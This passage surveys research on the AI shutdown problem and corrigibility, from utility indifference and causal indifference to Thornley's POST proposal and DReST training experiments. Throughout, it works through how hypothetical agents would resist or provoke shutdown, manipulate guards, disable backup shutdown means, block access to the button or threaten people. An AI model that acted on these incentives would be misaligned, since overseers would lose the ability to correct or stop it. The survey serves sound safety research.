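To deal with this, Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which the agent could expect to earn less than 5 if it were switched to its post-press rewards at that moment. The agent then gave up the car. It also made sure that a second assembly line, run by a subagent, could be stopped. Without the penalty, it had been indifferent between a line that would stop on command and an equally expensive one that would not.

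The penalty covers only what the post-press rewards measure. Those rewards count finished cars, so the agent has no reason to make a subagent stoppable if that subagent builds only petrol engines. Holtman expects capable agents to keep such subagents under control anyway, because an agent can't be sure which tasks it will need done later. He concludes that his design meets all five requirements if the world is not too hostile and engineers make the button hard to tamper with. But for subagents like the engine builder, the fourth requirement depends on his expectation about capable agents, which he has not proved. He also notes that an agent can meet every requirement and still do some lobbying for other reasons.

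Carey and Everitt prove a guarantee for utility indifference that depends on a similar assumption. It requires, among other conditions, that the agent can still shut down, along with any subagents, however it behaved earlier. They also show in Theorem 6 that the agent won't give up anything to keep this true. Nayebi likewise credits indifference with removing some shutdown incentives, but not with making the agent honest or ensuring that its successors inherit its shutdown behaviour.

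Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between their requirements. If the agent must act exactly like a U_N maximiser until somebody presses the button, it must choose A, as a U_N maximiser would. Making it choose B means accepting some loss of U_N, and they did not know how much loss would be right. Telling the agent to put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else would not work either, because it might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

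*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves that no agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both even a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown and a condition for making sane bets. The condition applies to choices between actions that leave the event equally likely. The choice between A and B could be one of these, and few people would consider A the sane option.

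Researchers are still trying to meet the requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. The paper claims that this method satisfies every requirement except the fourth, and offers an extension for that one. But *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override as a cost to AI agents, still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

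### Indifference in agents that learn

The agent discussed so far calculates what it would lose if the button were pressed. Many real systems learn by trial and error which actions earn reward, and one that is often interrupted may learn to avoid interruptions. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement from the institute where Soares worked, gives the example of an agent that learns to disable a red button. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, whose paper it announces, showed that some learning methods don't have this problem and that others are easy to fix.

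Suppose a robot is learning to fetch coffee, which is worth 10. It can take a short corridor, where half the time somebody makes it stop and it gets nothing, or a longer route, which is worth 8 and has no interruptions. In Q-learning, a common method, the robot values each place by the best action available there. It may learn that stopping in the corridor is worth 0, but it could also keep going, so it still values the corridor at 10 and continues to use it.

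A similar method, Sarsa, values each place by what the robot actually does next, so its estimate for the corridor moves towards 5 and the robot learns to take the longer route. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating the estimate after an interruption as if the robot had taken the best action instead. This resembles the bonus half of the compensation term, since in both cases the agent calculates as if the interruption had not reduced its reward. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists their method as an application of indifference.

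Arbital attributes the result to a limitation of Q-learners: they can't represent being interrupted, so they never learn to expect it. Orseau and Armstrong considered only agents that don't reflect on themselves or modify their own code, and according to Arbital, more general agents probably wouldn't share this limitation. *The Veto Variable* adds that the guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and describes what they learn in the long run, so it doesn't cover every agent a company might deploy. An agent that plans ahead could read about its shutdown button in its own documentation and start working around it before anyone had pressed it.

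## What does such an indifferent agent still do to a button it cannot reach?

With the compensation term, an agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely overall. But it can still gain by influencing which situations lead people to press the button. After a press, the agent gets what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. If people mostly press it after bad luck, the cases in which nobody presses are mostly lucky ones, so the compensation is large.

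The earlier examples with the guard left this out, because the AI's luck had no bearing on whether the guard pressed.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues explain the problem with a coin toss. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or first build a tiny arm that will press the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, half of the unpressed cases are heads, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the unpressed case is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The compensation then makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would do so even if building it reduced its payoff by any amount less than 5.

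The coin still lands tails as often as before, and the agent may know this. It builds the arm because, when the coin lands tails, it gets 10 if the button is pressed and nothing otherwise. Its choices match those of an agent that pursues U_N and is certain that the button will stay unpressed. Such an agent would believe that an arm that presses the button on tails guarantees heads.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". The coin example is consistent with Theorem 4 of Soares and colleagues, because the arm removes the unlucky outcomes from the unpressed case and so raises its average value.

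The same trick works however unlikely the good outcome is. Suppose normal work is worth 10, and the agent could instead take a gamble that pays 100 one time in a thousand and nothing otherwise. The gamble's expected value is only 0.1. But if the agent arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the gamble fails, the case where the button isn't pressed is worth 100, so the agent abandons its work and gambles. In 999 cases out of 1,000, it is shut down having achieved nothing.

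### Provoking people after bad luck

An agent that can't reach the button can't build the arm, but it can use the guard for the same purpose. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent may commit in advance to acting destructively after any disappointing result, so that people press the button in exactly those cases.

Suppose the AI's work depends on a delivery that is equally likely to be on time or late. The work is worth 10 if the delivery is on time and 0 if it is late, and the guard presses the button with probability 0.1 in either case. The AI could write a program that does serious damage if the delivery is late, which would raise the probability of a press in that case to 0.99. The damage is worth −100 in U_N. The table also includes a guard who is wary of good luck.

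| Situation | Chance of a press if on time | Chance of a press if late | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI carries on as normal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| The AI commits to damage if the delivery is late | 0.1 | 0.99 | 8.8 |
| The guard is wary of good luck | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

If the AI makes the commitment, the probability of an on-time delivery with no press is 0.45, and that of damage with no press is 0.005. The expected value given no press is therefore (0.45 × 10 − 0.005 × 100) / 0.455, or about 8.8. The commitment would remain worthwhile unless the damage were valued below about −445.

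The agent has to make this commitment before it knows whether the delivery is late. Once it knows the delivery is late, doing damage would gain it nothing, because the delivery is late whether or not the button is pressed. The danger therefore comes from what the agent sets up beforehand, such as a program that it can't cancel. An agent that simply prefers shutdown would provoke the guard whether or not the delivery was late, and its designers could stop it by lowering the value of shutdown. That wouldn't stop the indifferent agent, because its compensation rises to make up the difference.

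The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells this problem as a conversation with a computer scientist who keeps suggesting fixes. One fix is equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. The AI then has an incentive to terrify its user into pressing the button after every setback, because if setbacks always lead to a press, and a press is impossible, then by the AI's reasoning setbacks can't happen.

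The agent also has an opposite incentive, which is to remove anything that would cause a press after good news. In the coin example, suppose someone has already installed an arm that presses the button if the coin lands heads. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands tails, so the unpressed case is worth 0. Removing the arm raises that value to 5.

The wary guard in the table has the same effect as that arm. If U_N is flawed, an event that counts as good luck under it, such as the AI suddenly gaining a great deal of computing power, may be what people most need to stop. A guard who presses the button nine times in ten after such news, and one time in ten otherwise, reduces the AI's expected utility to 1. If the AI could persuade the guard to treat all news alike, its expected utility would rise to 5. Soares and colleagues expect the agent to try to modify its programmers to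 remove this tendency.

So the agent breaks the requirements not to cause a press and not to prevent one, even though it is indifferent to how likely a press is. It also breaks the rule against manipulating its programmers.

### Updating the compensation

The agent can gain from the arm because its compensation depends only on its first action, not on how the coin landed. Holtman's compensation, like Bob's payment in London, is based on the situation at the moment of the press. In the coin example, it would give the agent 0 for a press after tails, because the agent would also have had 0 without the press. The arm would then be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent would have no reason to build it.

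This works if the calculation includes the bad news. Holtman's simulated agent sees everything that happens in its factory. If the compensation still used the odds from before the toss, a press after tails would bring 5, and the arm would be worth 7.5. The updated compensation still needs Holtman's separate penalty to make the agent keep its machinery stoppable. Other researchers have looked for a single change that would solve both problems.

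### Fixed weights and the asteroid

Arbital's entry on utility indifference describes an agent that gives the two cases fixed weights, whatever the real chance of a press. It might rate each action a by

0.75 × E[U_N if unpressed; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S if pressed; a]

Since the weights never change, the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. It also cares how well a shutdown would go. The compensated agent left the stop function out of its heavy machinery to gain 0.1 in U_N. An agent with fixed weights includes it, because leaving it out is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1000 = −242.5 and including it is worth about 7.4.

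But the agent still manages the news by tying the button press to bad outcomes. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of striking Earth. The AI seizes the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. The asteroid then never strikes in cases where the button isn't pressed, so the AI behaves as if it had cut the chance of a strike to 25 per cent, the fixed weight it gives to a press. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and behave as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

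Suppose U_N is 100 if Earth escapes and 0 if it doesn't, and U_S ignores asteroids. Doing nothing adds 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 to the agent's score. A real mission that halved the danger, to about 50 per cent, would add 0.75 × 50 = 37.5. Committing to press the button after a strike adds 75, so the agent does that, and the asteroid is still just as likely to hit. If the button is out of reach, the agent needs people to press it after a strike, so it has a reason to provoke them.

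Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered using the true probability of a press as the weight, while having the agent treat that weight as fixed when choosing an action. The agent would then look for an action that is best given some weight and that also makes this weight correct. Arbital shows that there may be no such action. If the weight on a press is 10 per cent, the agent commits to pressing the button if the asteroid strikes, which makes the real chance of a press 99 per cent. With a weight of 99 per cent, the agent does better by pressing only if the asteroid misses, which makes the real chance 1 per cent. With a weight of 1 per cent, it goes back to pressing if the asteroid strikes, and the cycle repeats.

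### Treating the press as set from outside

Under all these designs, the agent learns something about the world from the button. If the arm presses the button on tails, an unpressed button is evidence of heads. Olah and Taylor's actual proposal removes this inference by having the agent imagine that somebody reaches in from outside and sets the button, without changing anything that happened before. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed the mathematics of such interventions, this is do(unpressed) or do(pressed). Setting the button this way gives the agent no evidence about the coin, just as pushing down a barometer's needle gives no evidence of a storm.

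Carey and Everitt attribute this method to Taylor and call it causal indifference. The agent picks the plan with the highest

E[U_N if do(unpressed)] + E[U_S if do(pressed)]

In the coin example, setting the button to unpressed leaves the coin as likely to land tails as heads, so the first part of the sum is 5 with or without the arm. The agent therefore won't sacrifice anything to build the arm. It also won't sacrifice anything to provoke or calm the guard, because the guard's decision has no effect on the button in either imagined case. In terms of a causal influence diagram, the agent plans as if there were no arrow from its action to the shutdown request.

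The agent also prepares for a press, since half of the sum is calculated as if the button is pressed. With the heavy machinery, leaving out the stop function gives 10 − 1000 = −990 and including it gives 9.9, so the agent includes it. Carey and Everitt say causal indifference gives agents a reason not to create subagents that resist shutdown. Their guarantee for causal indifference requires only that some obedient plan exists, while their guarantee for utility indifference requires more.

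Both guarantees assume that an agent with no interest in controlling the request will leave the human informed enough to make it when necessary. Carey and Everitt construct an example in which both methods fail to make the agent safe to instruct, and note that causal indifference gives the agent no reason to inform the human properly. A causally indifferent agent won't put any effort into deceiving the human or warning them.

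Taylor described two further problems, the second of which Yudkowsky had pointed out. The first is that the agent takes bad bets. In both imagined cases, the button's state has nothing to do with what the guard wants, although in reality the guard decides whether to press it. Suppose the guard wants to press it half the time and both utility functions count money. Somebody offers the agent a bet that pays 3 if the button's final state differs from the one the guard wanted, and costs 1 otherwise. The agent values this at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 and accepts, but it will lose almost every time.

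The other problem is worse for safety. When the agent plans for the unpressed case, it imagines that the button stays up even if the guard pushes it. A guard who pushes the button and sees nothing happen will try something else, such as cutting the power or, in Taylor's version, using bombs. So the agent has a reason to stop people from shutting it down by other means, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically.

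Suppose the guard pushes the button half the time and, if the button fails, cuts the power, which reduces the value of the AI's work from 10 to 0. The unpressed case is then worth 5. If the AI gives up 1 to convince the guard that cutting the power is never necessary, the unpressed case is worth 9. So the AI leaves the main button alone and tries to disable the backup, even though the main button works and the guard may never need the backup. People could promise not to use other means if the button fails, but such a promise would be hard to rely on and would defeat the purpose of a backup.

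The designers could instead add the power supply to what they treat as set from outside. But they would then have to add every other way people might stop the agent, and the agent would still have an incentive to interfere with any they missed. Penalties for specific kinds of deception have the same weakness.

Arbital's entry reports a broader suspicion that such an agent may misbehave because it gives little or no weight to the actual world, where button presses have ordinary causes.

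### Two subagents with a veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) splits the agent into two subagents. One pursues U_N and plans as if the button will stay unpressed whatever anyone does, while the other pursues U_S and plans as if the button will certainly be pressed. If they don't agree on an action, the AI takes a default one, such as doing nothing.

Each subagent is sure it knows whether somebody will press the button, so they make a bet that both expect to win. The normal subagent takes control if nobody presses the button, and the shutdown subagent takes control if somebody does. Before either takes control, each can veto any action it considers worse than the default. The shutdown subagent would therefore veto heavy machinery that can't stop and any successor agent that would ignore the button.

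A commenter suspected that the subagents would still agree to manipulate the button, and gave an example with three equally likely cases: somebody presses the button, nobody presses it, or the AI gains control of it. The first two cases are worth 0 to each subagent. The third is worth 6 to the normal subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent.

Suppose the subagents learn from the state of the button in the ordinary way. If they agree to press it in the third case, the normal subagent expects 0 and the shutdown subagent expects −3. If they agree not to press it, the normal subagent expects 3 and the shutdown subagent expects 0, so both prefer to keep the button up. But if each treats the button as set from outside, the normal subagent expects 2 and the shutdown subagent expects −2 whatever they agree to do, so neither has a reason to control the button. The commenter accepted this reply.

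The same commenter raised a more serious objection. The subagents have bet everything on the button's state, so they want an accurate reading of it. They don't care whether people can press the button, because they plan as if its state has nothing to do with people. But people could interfere with the reading by cutting the button's wires or blocking the camera's view of it. Both subagents would therefore like to put the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors and with no humans nearby.

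Wentworth and Lorell had already conceded that their AI would not try to keep the button working or protect its operators, and would not particularly care if it killed them as a side effect. One problem they listed with the default action is that if doing nothing is the best outcome for the shutdown subagent, the subagent vetoes everything and the AI never does any work. Another commenter worried that the subagent would veto investments because it expects to be shut down before they pay off. Wentworth replied that this depends on whether the shutdown utility counts the initial cost.

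The subagents would also take bad bets with outsiders who know that people cause button presses. Wentworth suggested adding a subagent with realistic beliefs that cares only about making money on the AI's internal bets, but he did not know whether this would bring back the incentive to influence the button. Partly because of such bets, he and Lorell were less confident that the AI would avoid manipulation than they were in the proposal's other claims.

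### Planning for a world where the button does nothing

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) separates the world an agent acts in from the world it plans in. The agent learns a model of its surroundings, and the designers alter the model so that the stop button has no effect on the agent. The agent works out the best action in this altered world and takes that action in the real one. If somebody presses the real button, a separate rule makes the agent do nothing from then on.

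In the planning world, an arm that presses the button on tails changes neither the coin nor what the agent can do next, so building it would waste effort. The agent has no direct incentive to prevent a press either, since a press would not reduce its reward there. Only the agent in the planning world maximises the reward function, while the real agent copies its actions. According to Holtman, the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the real button reduces its real reward treats these two agents as one.

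Such an agent can still have indirect incentives to control the button. Holtman gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips and may consider threatening to kill everyone unless people help it. If its model of people is accurate, it may predict that the threat will work better if it first blocks their access to the stop button, even though that button does nothing in the planning world. The agent would then block access to the real button too.

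Holtman's answer relies partly on the overseers. If the agent predicts that they would always reach the button before it could block access, it has no reason to try. He also adds two automatic stops, one that halts the agent after a fixed time and one that halts it if its expected utility in the planning world exceeds a limit. A plan to coerce everyone might have such high expected utility that it triggers the second stop before the agent acts. A plan that looks only fairly promising may stay under the limit, and Holtman accepts that the agent would then be unsafe.

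The agent can also take precautions against the people in its planning world. In a related design, people use an input terminal to correct the agent's reward function, but the terminal doesn't work in the planning world. Holtman ran simulations in which the people there, unable to correct the agent, physically attacked it. Expecting such attacks gives the agent a reason to guard against them, and it takes the same precautions in the real world, where the terminal works and people may not have planned to attack. Taylor's agent prepares for people with bombs for much the same reason.

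One of the remaining problems is that the agent might take the terminal apart for scrap metal or spare parts, and distance does help with this. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the paperclip factory and giving the agent a steady supply of scrap metal and spare parts closer by.

His design deals with the main direct incentive to resist a press, but he doesn't claim that it removes all risk, and he recommends several redundant safeguards to deal with the rest.

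### Why researchers disagree about whether the problem is solved

Causal indifference, the two subagents and counterfactual planning all succeed in the narrowest sense. They remove the agent's direct reason to make a press more or less likely, and they don't reward it for tying presses to bad luck. Updating the compensation does the same in a world like Holtman's factory. Whether this solves the problem depends on what else a solution has to do.

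One dispute is about successor agents. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* argued that Holtman had solved Soares and colleagues' version of the problem in 2019, with the compensation he tested in the car factory. Wentworth spent about an hour on Holtman's paper and concluded that the method basically does not work, because the agent would create successors that resist shutdown. The commenter replied that the agent with the extra penalty did not create such successors in Holtman's simulation, and offered to program any counterexample.

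Wentworth then proposed a case in which an agent must choose between two machines. One makes petrol cars forever, and the other switches to electric cars when somebody presses the button. He expected the compensated agent to prefer the machine that never switches, but was less confident about the version with the extra penalty. The exchange ended without a result. Part of the disagreement may come from a difference between the machines. Holtman's assembly line stopped on command, whereas Wentworth's machine switches by itself, and an agent that still counts petrol cars would see the switch as lost production.

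If that is the difference, it also matters for counterfactual planning. Removing the button's effect on the agent does not necessarily remove its effect on machines the agent builds. If machines in the planning world stop after a press, the agent has a reason to build ones that don't.

People also disagree about which flaws a solution may have. Another commenter thought that the original problem rules out agents that act on false beliefs, including agents that take bad bets. By that standard, causal indifference and the two subagents both fail. Wentworth would prefer to avoid bad bets but did not consider them decisive, since he expects corrigible agents to be inefficient in at least some ways. An AI that occasionally loses money may be acceptable if its button works. It is harder to accept that the false assumption behind those losses also makes the AI want to disable the backup.

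The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets a higher standard, which includes the agent installing the same button in any robots it builds. It reports that nobody came up with a really good idea at workshops with several mathematicians, including a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It adds that far more people have worked on string theory than on this problem, so the failure does not show that no solution exists. Wentworth thought Holtman's 2019 paper added a new patch for each failure and would therefore fail in situations that nobody had considered.

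Carey and Everitt compared several methods in a single framework and concluded in 2023 that no existing algorithm gave agents a reason to accept correction in every plausible toy example. Part of their standard is that the human knows enough to give the right instruction, and an agent can undermine that knowledge even if it doesn't care about the button.

Others doubt that expected utility theory is the right framework. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* called it a dead end for this purpose because it describes people, companies and language models poorly. Another replied that it is still the best available theory of rational agents, and that its gaps are no reason to discard its conclusions.

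## Does the problem arise for every agent that has preferences?

The theorems that Soares and colleagues proved in 2015 cover only agents that maximise expected utility. Someone who doubts that real AI systems do this could set those theorems aside, because designers can't give shutdown the wrong utility in an agent that has no utility function. Thornley points out this limitation and, in 2024, published proofs of three theorems that assume less about the agent. Two of them use only the agent's preferences between prospects, without numbers for how good each outcome is. A prospect is an outcome or a set of outcomes with probabilities attached.

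### Preventing, leaving or causing the press

Thornley's First Theorem is about what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three actions. If it leaves the button alone, it expects people to press the button with probability g. It can also try to prevent the press, which lowers this probability to f, or try to cause the press, which raises it to h. If somebody presses the button, the agent stops immediately, and otherwise it carries on. The agent's action affects only the probability of a press, not what the agent can expect after the button is pressed or left unpressed.

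This definition covers a button that is out of reach, because f, g and h can differ even if the agent never touches anything. The probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so an agent that wrongly believes it can persuade the guard is still in a shutdown-influencing state. The definition doesn't cover a button that the agent thinks it can't affect, such as one triggered by a coin toss.

The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

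- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes one prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting whatever it prefers.
- If it is indifferent between some prospects, it doesn't mind how probability is divided among them.
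- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to influence the button.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers running to being shut down, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers being shut down. Preventing the press, causing it and leaving the button alone can each end with the agent running or shut down, but with different probabilities, so the agent picks the action that makes its preferred result most likely.

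In the guard example, the AI left the guard alone if shutdown was worth between 7.75 and 10.25, because influencing the guard lowered the value of its work by 1. An agent in a shutdown-influencing state loses nothing by exerting influence, so even the slightest preference is enough to make it do so.

Developers can't easily avoid the theorem's conclusion by building an agent that breaks one of these conditions. An agent that can't think one step ahead, or doesn't care about its chances, would be of little use. The most promising option is to break the last condition by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in such training, because the dislike might be too narrow or too weak. He gives the same reasons against relying on penalties.

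### Why a useful agent cares when it stops

The First Theorem also does not apply to an agent that has no preference about whether somebody presses the button. The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely lack such a preference. It keeps the first two conditions in the list and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

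Thornley's example is an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should generally prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It must then prefer a short run with 4 facts to that same long run, because it prefers 4 facts to 3 in a short run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, at most 6 can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

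The earlier argument about the half-built bridge generalizes. The more finely an agent distinguishes between good and bad work, the more often it will care when it stops. By the First Theorem, it will then try to influence the button whenever it can do so without giving anything up. The Second Theorem doesn't settle whether the agent will prefer running longer or stopping sooner, so the agent could try either to prevent the button press or to cause it.

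### The cost of patience

Influencing a guard usually takes time or other resources, so an agent might leave the guard alone to save effort. The Third Theorem covers this case. It represents how well the agent achieves its goal at each step as a number, and it assumes that the agent is patient, meaning that it sometimes accepts less now in return for more later.

Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 1 fact today for 3 more tomorrow. It prefers 4 facts today and 8 tomorrow to 5 each day, and 5 each day to 6 today and 2 tomorrow. Now suppose it could instead discover 5 facts today and be shut down overnight.

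If the agent would rather discover 5 facts on each day than discover 5 today and then be shut down, it also prefers discovering 4 today and 8 tomorrow to the shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to be running tomorrow. If it would rather be shut down, it also prefers the shutdown to discovering 6 facts today and 2 tomorrow, so it would give up a fact today to be stopped. If it is indifferent, it would make either sacrifice.

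The sacrifice can be large. In Thornley's example, the agent prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first, and considers a step without discoveries no better than being off. So it would give up all 50 facts to prevent a shutdown before the second step.

More patient agents will sacrifice more to influence the button, but an agent with no patience at all would pursue only the next moment's gain. Developers could train an agent to care less about later rewards, which Thornley finds promising. However, even slight impatience makes the agent less useful, and unless it has no patience at all, it will still be willing to sacrifice something to influence the button.

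He says the key question for this approach is whether people can keep the actual sacrifice required to influence the button greater than the agent is willing to make. Putting the button out of reach can make direct interference very difficult, but it doesn't make talking to the guard any harder.

### Having no preference without being indifferent

Thornley examined each condition of his theorems, asking whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether that would help. He found no condition that clearly met both criteria. Armstrong's utility indifference violates the condition that preferences don't depend on which other options are available, but it has the problems that Soares and colleagues found. Thornley was still exploring what would happen if an agent violated the completeness condition.

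An agent can lack a preference between two options by being indifferent or by having what philosophers call a preferential gap. Suppose the fact-finding agent has no preference between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, and the long run then improves to 4 facts. If the agent was indifferent, it now prefers the long run, because any improvement breaks a tie. If it had a preferential gap, it may still have no preference, just as someone torn between careers in law and music will probably remain torn if the law firm adds £100 to the salary.

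If shutdown has a fixed value, an agent is indifferent between shutting down and continuing to operate only when the two are equal in value. Any unexpected gain from continuing makes the agent prefer to continue, so the compensation term has to restore the equality each time. An agent with a wide enough preferential gap doesn't need this compensation, because it still has no preference between the two options after such a gain.

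*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) builds a proposal on this idea. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down, and its length is how long that takes. Under POST, short for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, which makes it useful, but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. For example, a fact-finding agent that satisfies POST prefers finding 5 facts to finding 4 in a long trajectory, but has no preference between either of these and finding 3 in a short one.

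Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. If an agent that satisfies POST can decide exactly how long to run, it picks a length at random and then does the best work it can in that time.

### From random choice to leaving the button alone

An agent that chooses between run lengths at random might also decide at random whether to resist a shutdown. Thornley answers that agents in the real world never choose between options that each guarantee a length. Whatever an agent does, it has some chance of stopping early and some chance of stopping late. A competent agent also gives every length some probability, because no later evidence could change its mind about a length it had ruled out. Its options therefore differ only in how likely each length is and in what the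 agent would achieve in a run of that length.

He then assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. In his example, a wheel picks each customer's flavour at an ice cream shop, and a customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the server to make pistachio more likely. Together with POST and a few other conditions, this assumption implies what Thornley calls neutrality, which means the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

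In his main example, an agent cares only about making paperclips. It can either allow a shutdown or give up one paperclip to make the shutdown less likely.

| Option | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped late | Chance of stopping late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each length of time it might run. Whether it stops early or late, allowing the shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting would, so it allows the shutdown.

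The same rule works in the guard example. Carrying on as normal is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, while reassuring or alarming the guard is worth 9. If somebody presses it, all three actions are worth c. A neutral agent therefore carries on as normal, whatever the value of c. Putting the button out of reach also helps, because interfering with it directly then takes resources, and a neutral agent gains nothing by using them.

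Neutrality doesn't determine every choice. Suppose an agent can earn a dollar now, or earn nothing now and three dollars later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if the agent is shut down early, and waiting is better if it is shut down late. Thornley adds further conditions to derive a rule for these cases, called Neutrality+. The agent works out an action's expected utility for each possible running time and adds up the results, ignoring how likely each running time is. Taking the dollar scores 1 for early shutdown and 1 for late shutdown, a total of 2. Waiting scores 0 and 3, a total of 3, so the agent waits. Designers can give some running times more weight than others, as long as the agent's actions don't change the weights.

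Such an agent acts as if it were certain that it can't affect when it will be shut down, but its beliefs can be accurate. Thornley considers this safer than giving an agent the belief that shutdown is impossible, which the agent might discover is false. Such an agent also prepares for early shutdowns, unlike the compensated agent, which acts as if nobody will ever press the button.

Neutrality still doesn't meet Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility, because a neutral agent won't use any resources to repair a broken shutdown button if the repair's only effect is to make an early shutdown more likely.

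### Cases in which a neutral agent still interferes

A neutral agent may block a shutdown by accident. In Thornley's example, the agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. It would have left the button alone if the button had been somewhere else, so Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

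The agent may also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose that if it resists and is still running at the second step, it concludes that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at that step instead of 2. Resisting is then better if the agent stops late, with 10 paperclips against 3, but still worse if it stops early. If both lengths have equal weight, Neutrality+ favours resistance by 10 to 4.

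Thornley replies that resisting successfully with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. With his numbers, this raises its chance of reaching the second step from 0.1 to 0.1001. His reply assumes that low-effort attempts rarely work, which is plausible for an agent trying to get through concrete. But a persuasive agent might calm a guard with one well-chosen sentence.

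Neutrality+ also has the problem of managing the news. It resembles the fixed-weight rule in Arbital's entry on utility indifference, but with one weight for each possible length instead of one each for pressed and unpressed. Suppose an agent makes $1 at each of its first two steps, and a coin toss decides whether it can make $3 (good news) or nothing (bad news) at the third. After bad news it will certainly reach the third step, but after good news there is an 80 per cent chance that people will stop it first. The agent could build a robot in advance that resists on its behalf after good news and cuts this chance to 20 per cent.

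The robot doesn't change what the agent earns if the agent stops before the third step. But it makes good news more common when the agent reaches that step, which raises the agent's expected earnings in those cases from $2.50 to $3.33. The agent therefore builds the robot if it is free, which breaks the requirement not to prevent the press, but not if it costs $1. With equal weights, the agent builds the robot only if it costs less than about 42 cents.

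Thornley expects such schemes to cause little trouble in practice. The agent has to commit itself before it hears the news, because afterwards it would no longer gain by resisting. A neutral agent also commits itself in whichever way uses the fewest resources, even if this makes immediate shutdown much more likely, so people will probably notice. This reason for optimism depends on secrecy taking more resources than openness.

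### Training agents with DReST

POST has a practical advantage as a training target because developers can easily observe how long an agent runs. They can reward POST accurately without first taking on the hard task of defining every way to manipulate a button, including everything an agent might say to a guard.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, gave the first evidence for a training method called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent goes through the same environment many times, and its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. For collecting a coin of value c in its i-th run, the agent receives

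λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one.

Suppose the agent can choose between a long run and a short run, λ is 0.9, and its first run is long. If it chooses a long run again, its reward is multiplied by about 0.95. If it chooses a short run, its reward is multiplied by about 1.05. After two long runs, the multipliers are 0.9 for another long run and 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect the most valuable coins it can.

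The first experiments used simple agents in a single gridworld, a small grid of squares that an agent moves around. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) checked whether the behaviour carries over to new environments by training neural networks on 976 gridworlds and testing them on 200 new ones. None of the test grids was a rotation, reflection or shifted copy of a training grid. Each grid had coins and a button that delayed shutdown. In one grid, the agent could either reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown or press the button and have time to reach one worth 4.

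Cullen and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained each agent for 100 million steps. They compared DReST with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins. Neutrality here measures how random the agent's choice of length is, from 0 if it always chooses the same length to 1 if it splits evenly between two. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The table gives average results on the test grids over five training runs.

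| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
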